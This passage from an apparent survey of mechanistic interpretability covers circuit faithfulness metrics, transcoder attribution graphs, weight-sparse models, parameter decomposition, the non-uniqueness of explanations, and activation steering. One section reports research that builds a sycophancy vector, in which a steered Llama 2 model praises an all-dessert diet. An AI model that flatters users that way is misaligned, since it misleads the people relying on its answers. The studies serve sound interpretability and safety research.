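$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

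where $h_{ij}$ is what component $i$ sends to component $j$, and $M$ is the measure of the behaviour. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but its straight-line approximation can miss nonlinear effects and interactions.

### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components $S$ and a behaviour $B$. Let $M(x)$ be the model's performance on input $x$, $M(x;\, S \text{ off})$ its performance when reference values replace the activations of $S$, and $M(x;\, \bar{S} \text{ off})$ its performance when they replace everything outside $S$. Then

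$$\text{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(x;\, S \text{ off})]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(x)]},$$

$$\text{Sufficiency}(S,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(x;\, \bar{S} \text{ off})]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[M(x)]}.$$

With the MLP blocks left on, the indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87. The three name-mover heads do most of the copying in normal operation, but when Wang and colleagues switched off all three, the score difference fell by only 5%, a necessity of about 0.05. This was because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

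Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer and needs only one. The first route alone has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A researcher would report it as the whole mechanism after testing only sufficiency, or dismiss it after testing only necessity.

Completeness is the extent to which the identified components account for the behaviour. For methods that reconstruct activations, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring the share of performance that the reconstruction preserves:

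$$\text{Loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions. If the loss is 2.7 normally, 4.7 with the activations ablated and 3.1 with the reconstruction, recovery is $(3.1-4.7)/(2.7-4.7) = 0.8$.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition. For every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, removing $K$ should leave the circuit and the full model $M$ performing about equally well, so that

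$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $F$ is the average score difference. In the two-route example, let $C$ be the first route and remove all of it. The circuit now scores 0 and the model still scores 1, which exposes the missing route.

The indirect-object circuit passed this test for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal score difference. High sufficiency is weak evidence that a circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the full one on sufficiency, yet removing random subsets quickly showed that it was incomplete.

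### From heads to features

An attention head can have many unrelated jobs, and an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, many of them polysemantic. Researchers have therefore tried to build circuits from features instead. A sparse autoencoder learns features by rewriting an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

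$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

Each entry of $z$ is one feature's strength, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The features usually far outnumber the entries in $h$. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, which keeps most features at zero on each token. Researchers then label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

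A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place but does not show how an MLP block turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder has the same form but takes the MLP block's input and learns to predict its output, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

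$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared errors summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

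To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They keep the original attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and at every layer and token they add an "error node" containing whatever the transcoder missed. The replacement model's outputs then match the original model's exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up for anything the features get wrong. The match also holds only for that prompt, since the errors differ from one input to the next, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

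With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature $t$ is a simple sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term is an edge in an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the words of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph and group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

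### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

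The graph contained both routes. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated "say Austin" features, which raised the probability of "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main connections in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. In similar experiments, Ameisen and colleagues used a multiple of −1, so a feature with an activation of 5 would go to −5.

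Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the Texas features. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the intermediate step. They identified features for California from a prompt about Oakland, then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed larger activations.

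The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, but weaker evidence for the details of the graph. Inhibition gives transcoder features negative activations, which they never have in normal operation, so it puts the model in an unusual state. The intervention also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph, and the researchers usually choose the layer that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

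An arithmetic example shows the limits of using a circuit to predict a model's behaviour. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

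Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Agreement was reasonable one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

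One reason is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token, and the error for the 18-layer model was 11.5%. When the model refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Even small errors can greatly reduce performance. In a result cited by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder reduced its performance to what it would have reached with 10% of its training compute.

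*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that researchers use to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths with no error nodes. The best transcoder in the paper's comparison scored 0.90 on completeness but only 0.62 on replacement. Small gaps compound along a path. If each of five steps were 90% explained, the whole path would be about 59% explained ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

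Scores vary by model and transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Training the transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

These scores describe unsimplified graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure the sufficiency of the simplified diagrams in their case studies, because the diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. Measured sufficiency can be low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes feature circuits that explained only 0.21 of the behaviour at the size the researchers interpreted. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

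Attention is a larger omission. The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits how the model matches the current "Aunt" with the earlier one, the step that defines an induction head. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of the "B" in the prompt, but not how it identifies 1945 as the right answer.

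The graphs also show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they compare prompts about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

It is unclear how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that around half of feature activity in late layers came from features that closely matched single neurons. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. Transcoders did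 capture more specific concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Features that did not match neurons also varied more between training runs, so another run might suggest a different circuit.

### Models with sparse weights

Researchers can train a model to have simple circuits from the start, instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

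One circuit closes a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit explains what they do in this task but not everything they do.

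A second circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Predicting this failure is a harder test of the circuit than reproducing the model's usual answers, because the inputs were unlike those used to find the circuit.

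The simplicity may extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an interpretable role on their own, unlike weights in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a smaller effect.

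### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary trained model but looks for parts in its weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where each piece reads the activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The aim is to find pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. The first version of the method stored every component as a full-sized copy of the network, which used a great deal of memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by using these smaller pieces, but tested them only on toy models with known mechanisms.

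*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and require the model's output to stay the same. They choose some of these numbers at random and others to disrupt the output as much as possible.

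This method is stricter than the sufficiency test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. Two pieces outside the circuit might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the answer. The sufficiency test could miss both pieces, while this method should identify both as important.

The model used an average of 205 pieces per token, out of about 10,000 that were ever active. Unlike transcoders, the method also covers the weights that determine attention patterns, and many of the pieces it found in those weights spanned several heads.

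The decomposition still failed to capture much of the model's ability. With all the pieces switched on, the decomposed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. With only the pieces that the method identified as important, it performed as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%. The decomposition was also fragile. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions had a divergence of 0.83 from the original's, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps the divergence was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they regard the result after 160 steps as a clear failure.

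## Could a different circuit or set of features explain the same behaviour?

Often it could, and researchers who have searched for alternative explanations have usually found them. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets researchers' standards for explaining a behaviour. The tests in the previous section measure how well one proposed circuit performs, but not whether another would perform just as well.

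### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check the candidate explanations one by one. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" gives the same answer as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" for any inputs A and B. An explanation has to specify which gates the network computes and which neurons compute them.

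One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs to give 0, 1 or 2 is an "or" gate if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", but an "and" gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

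The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Researchers take the value of one step from a different input, insert it into the algorithm, and make the matching change to the neurons. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same output as the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms that compute XOR differently and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

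When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

Running a sub-network on its own tests only whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, so a test of completeness would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits. We also cannot list every circuit in a large language model, so we do not know how far these numbers apply to such models. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

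### How the ablation method changes the score

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Suppose a circuit adds 3 points to the model's score for the right answer, and a component outside it adds 2 points on every prompt. If we set the outside component to zero, the circuit retains 60% of that score. Replacing the component with its average removes only what varies between prompts, so the component still adds 2 points and the circuit appears to retain 100%.

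*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, and found that small changes in the ablation method often changed their faithfulness scores significantly. The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% therefore applies only to the ablation that Wang and colleagues chose. To compare two rival circuits fairly, researchers need to use the same ablation for both.

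### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Circuits built from features can also vary because the features come from a dictionary that researchers must train. A "seed" determines the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its vectors for reading and writing activations both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

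Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their features when trained with different random seeds. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds produced matches for more features, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

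Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, although features that appeared in more dictionaries tended to be easier to interpret. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

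Larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on total activity described in the previous section were more stable than those using TopK, a newer method that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller dictionaries trained with the penalty shared more than 90% of their features. But stability alone doesn't show that the model uses the features, since two runs could produce the same error.

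### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

If a dictionary has found a model's real features, it should do much better than one made largely of random directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three restricted dictionaries. In the first, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the part that determines when each feature is active. In the second, they instead fixed the vectors that detect features and trained the rest. In the third, which they call "soft-frozen", each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

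On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the restricted dictionaries scored close to the fully trained ones on three tests. To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each feature and another used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. When a probe had to identify a concept from a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

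The closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen dictionaries, which were only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$), so these dictionaries could learn a good deal. Dictionaries whose directions could not move at all explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.79 for soft-frozen dictionaries and 0.85 for a fully trained one, and scored 0.57–0.62 on the city test. They still matched trained dictionaries on the probe test (0.70 each in one comparison). Among more than 73,000 features, some will match a concept by chance.

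Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. TopK was the less stable type across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so a more stable type of dictionary may not recover more of the true features.

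Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticise the tests, not sparse autoencoders in general. If a new kind of dictionary clearly beat the random controls, that would be better evidence that it had found real features. Autoencoder features can also be compared with individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The same behaviour can therefore have one compact explanation in terms of neurons and another in terms of autoencoder features.

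### Matching a network to any algorithm

In a large model, a step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to a few neurons, so researchers look for it in a transformed version of the activations. They choose an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that splits an activation into two parts, $\phi(h) = (u, r)$. The part $u$ is supposed to represent one variable of the algorithm, and $r$ contains everything else. If another input gives $\phi(h') = (u', r')$, the researchers insert

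$$\tilde{h} = \phi^{-1}(u', r)$$

into the network and check whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. When all such interventions match, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. The most common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a $\phi$ that only rotates the activations, so $u$ is a set of directions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes meaningless if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. These conditions include that the activations at every layer still distinguish all possible inputs, and that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. $\phi$ can then work like a lookup table. It recovers the input from $h$, computes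 the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and, after the swap, returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that can't. They trained maps on Pythia models for the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, the interchange accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, because the map itself had learned to do the task, as a powerful probe can.

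The theorem's conclusion no longer follows if $\phi$ is restricted to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This is some evidence that they reflect what the model has learned. However, a rotation will miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

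Another safeguard is to test the map on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed, so its perfect score on familiar names had come partly from memorising them. Running the same analysis on a model with random weights is also a useful control, because a high score on that model must come from the map.

### Patching through an unused pathway

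Even a method restricted to single directions can identify the wrong mechanism. In the network with neurons $(x, 0, x)$ described earlier, patching along $(1,1,0)$ changed the output through a neuron that is normally always zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. It used DAS to find a direction for name order in an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the circuit there.

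This patch, mentioned earlier, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after they removed the equivalent part. This error is easy to make in MLP blocks. The block here has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on the output.

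Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the MLP direction was never a convincing finding, because patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. The 46.7% figure measures a change in log-odds, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve but the model still chooses that name. The other side replies that several components often contribute to one answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

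Wu and colleagues also show that a good direction can fail the check. In the three-neuron network, the output normally comes from the third neuron, so $(0,0,1)$ should pass. The full check removes the first neuron and also combinations that cancel out, such as $(0,-1,2)$. When they patched from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along what remained of $(0,0,1)$, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for the misleading direction $(1,1,0)$ gives 2.6, which is closer to 5. If we rescale the remaining vectors to length 1, both give 5. The check therefore fails to identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

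The two teams disagree less about the measurements. Both found an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP block. In the residual stream, the first team found 74.8% and Wu and colleagues found about 70%. The residual-stream direction is therefore a much better candidate than the MLP direction for how GPT-2 represents the order of the names.

### Rival accounts of the same networks

Networks trained on group operations show how two explanations can both fit the evidence. The group $S_5$ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

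Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained such networks using representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. They found that the weights of individual neurons were concentrated on particular irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead proposed that the network sorts the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as five sets of 24 based on where each one moves the fifth object.

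A single neuron can fit both accounts. Suppose its weight for a rearrangement $g$ depends only on where $g$ moves the fifth object. The weight is then the same for every member of a coset. But it is also

$$f(g) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j\, P_{j5}(g),$$

where $c_j$ is the weight for position $j$, and $P_{j5}(g)$ is 1 if $g$ moves the fifth object to position $j$ and 0 otherwise. These are entries of the matrix that represents $g$. Once we subtract its average, $f$ belongs to a single irreducible representation. Finding such a neuron therefore cannot settle which account is right. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* itself warns that several theories can fit the same observations, and recommends treating a proposed mechanism as a theory until experiments have tested it thoroughly.

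*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both accounts correctly describe the weights of individual neurons, but neither explains precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. It proposes a fuller account and turns it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program can take shortcuts only where the proposed structure allows them. On 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the program averaged 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for a brute-force check.

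This is a harder test than finding a pattern in the weights, because the explanation has to account for the network's overall accuracy. The proposed explanation failed the test for some of the 100 networks, and inspection showed that it did not apply to them. Even networks trained on the same task may need different explanations.

### Benchmarks and known mechanisms

Researchers can reduce the number of plausible explanations by testing their methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding an algorithm's variables in the activations. DAS, which learns from examples of the variable it is looking for, did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

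*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on the benchmark, combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did discarding components whose effects were unstable. Both approaches favour components that different analyses agree on. Nonlinear methods also brought large improvements in finding variables. Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason to treat these improvements cautiously, since a more flexible map can score higher by doing more of the task itself.

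A benchmark can rank methods without showing that the best one has found the true mechanism. To show that, researchers need a case where they already know the mechanism, or at least have good independent evidence about it. One candidate is how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 41. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) traced this mainly to four late MLP blocks and the attention heads that pass information to them. When the researchers patched every connection outside this circuit, performance did not change.

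*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this task to test a newer method, circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders. The two methods rely on different assumptions, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than a second success with either one. But it wouldn't prove the circuit is unique, because the original account also came from patching.

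Small networks whose algorithm the researchers know exactly allow a stricter test. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy model of this kind in which transcoders failed by replacing multi-step computations with sums of single-step ones that gave the same results. A transcoder feature can write directly to all later layers, so it can skip the intermediate steps. In the Dallas example, this would mean a graph that goes straight from Dallas to Austin even if the model first computes that the state is Texas. The swap of Texas for California guards against this error because Lindsey and colleagues performed it in the original model.

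### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network can likewise be useful without being the only one. Someone who wants to predict or control a model needs an explanation that works on new cases. If replacing the Texas features with California ones reliably makes a model answer "Sacramento", that result holds even if another dictionary would split Texas into five features.

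Alternative explanations matter when they predict different things. Two proposed circuits may predict the same behaviour on every ordinary prompt but different behaviour when someone removes a component, so removing it can rule one of them out. Wang and colleagues ran a small-scale test of this kind when they patched the repeated name and its position separately.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to defend. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Even if one dictionary contains no feature for lying, a dictionary trained from a different random seed might contain one.

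## What does it show when adding a vector changes what a model does?

When adding a vector changes what a model does, it shows that moving the activations along that direction influences the output, at the strength and on the prompts that researchers tested. The model may not normally use that direction, and the test does not show how the change reaches the output. Other vectors may have the same effect, and a vector that changes one behaviour often changes others too.

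### The representation engineering programme

Zou and colleagues expect a concept such as honesty to be spread across the whole representation rather than confined to a few neurons. To read it, they show the model a set of texts, ask how much of the concept each one contains, and record the activations at the last token. They then take the difference in activations between the two texts in each of many pairs, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. They call this direction the "reading vector", and 5 to 128 texts are usually enough to compute it.

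Reading vectors for truthfulness were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When three LLaMA-2 chat models chose the answer to which they assigned the highest probability, they were right 32% of the time on average. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the reading vector raised this to between 57% and 61%.

Like any probe result, this shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues also recommend causal experiments, including tests of necessity and sufficiency similar to those for circuits. In their own experiments, they mainly read concepts and strengthened or weakened them.

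The second half of the programme is control. The simplest method adds the reading vector to the activations, which shifts them in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues got much stronger effects by running each input under two contrasting prompts and adding the difference between the resulting activations. This requires extra computation on every input, so they also trained a small set of additional weights to reproduce the effect. The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes a later article by Dan Hendrycks, one of the programme's founders, that lists further uses, including making models forget hazardous knowledge and resist adversarial attacks.

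### Building a sycophancy vector

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built a steering vector for it from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. With $N$ questions, the vector for layer $\ell$ is

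$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(q_i, c_i^+) - h_\ell(q_i, c_i^-)\right],$$

where $h_\ell(q_i, c_i^+)$ is the activation at the answer letter when question $q_i$ ends with the sycophantic answer, and $c_i^-$ is the other answer. While the model writes its reply, the researcher replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$ at every token after the user's prompt. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less.

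The two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, so most of the question's contribution cancels out. The difference between "A" and "B" also cancels out if each letter is the sycophantic answer equally often. Other researchers use different methods to guard against such surface differences. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes both texts in a pair end with the same answer token. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) removes the longest and shortest examples until both groups have the same average length, because the vector might otherwise encode length.

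To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried each one with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = -1$ on 50 new questions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, vectors worked best around layer 13. A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. They limited $\alpha$ because larger values made the text worse.

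When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with $\alpha = 2$ and recommended a balanced diet with $\alpha = -2$. The average effect was smaller. GPT-4's mean sycophancy rating for open-ended answers, on a ten-point scale, was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.26 with $\alpha = -1$. On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector from the 13-billion-parameter model lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. The same method raised the probability of answers that accept human correction from 0.57 to 0.83, so the failure was specific to sycophancy.

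### Where side effects come from

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the later layers compute two scores from it. The agreement score is $h_1$. The warning score is $h_2 - 0.25h_1$, and the model adds a safety warning to its answer whenever this score is positive. If sycophantic examples have the average activation $(3,1)$ and honest ones $(1,2)$, the steering vector is the difference, $(2,-1)$.

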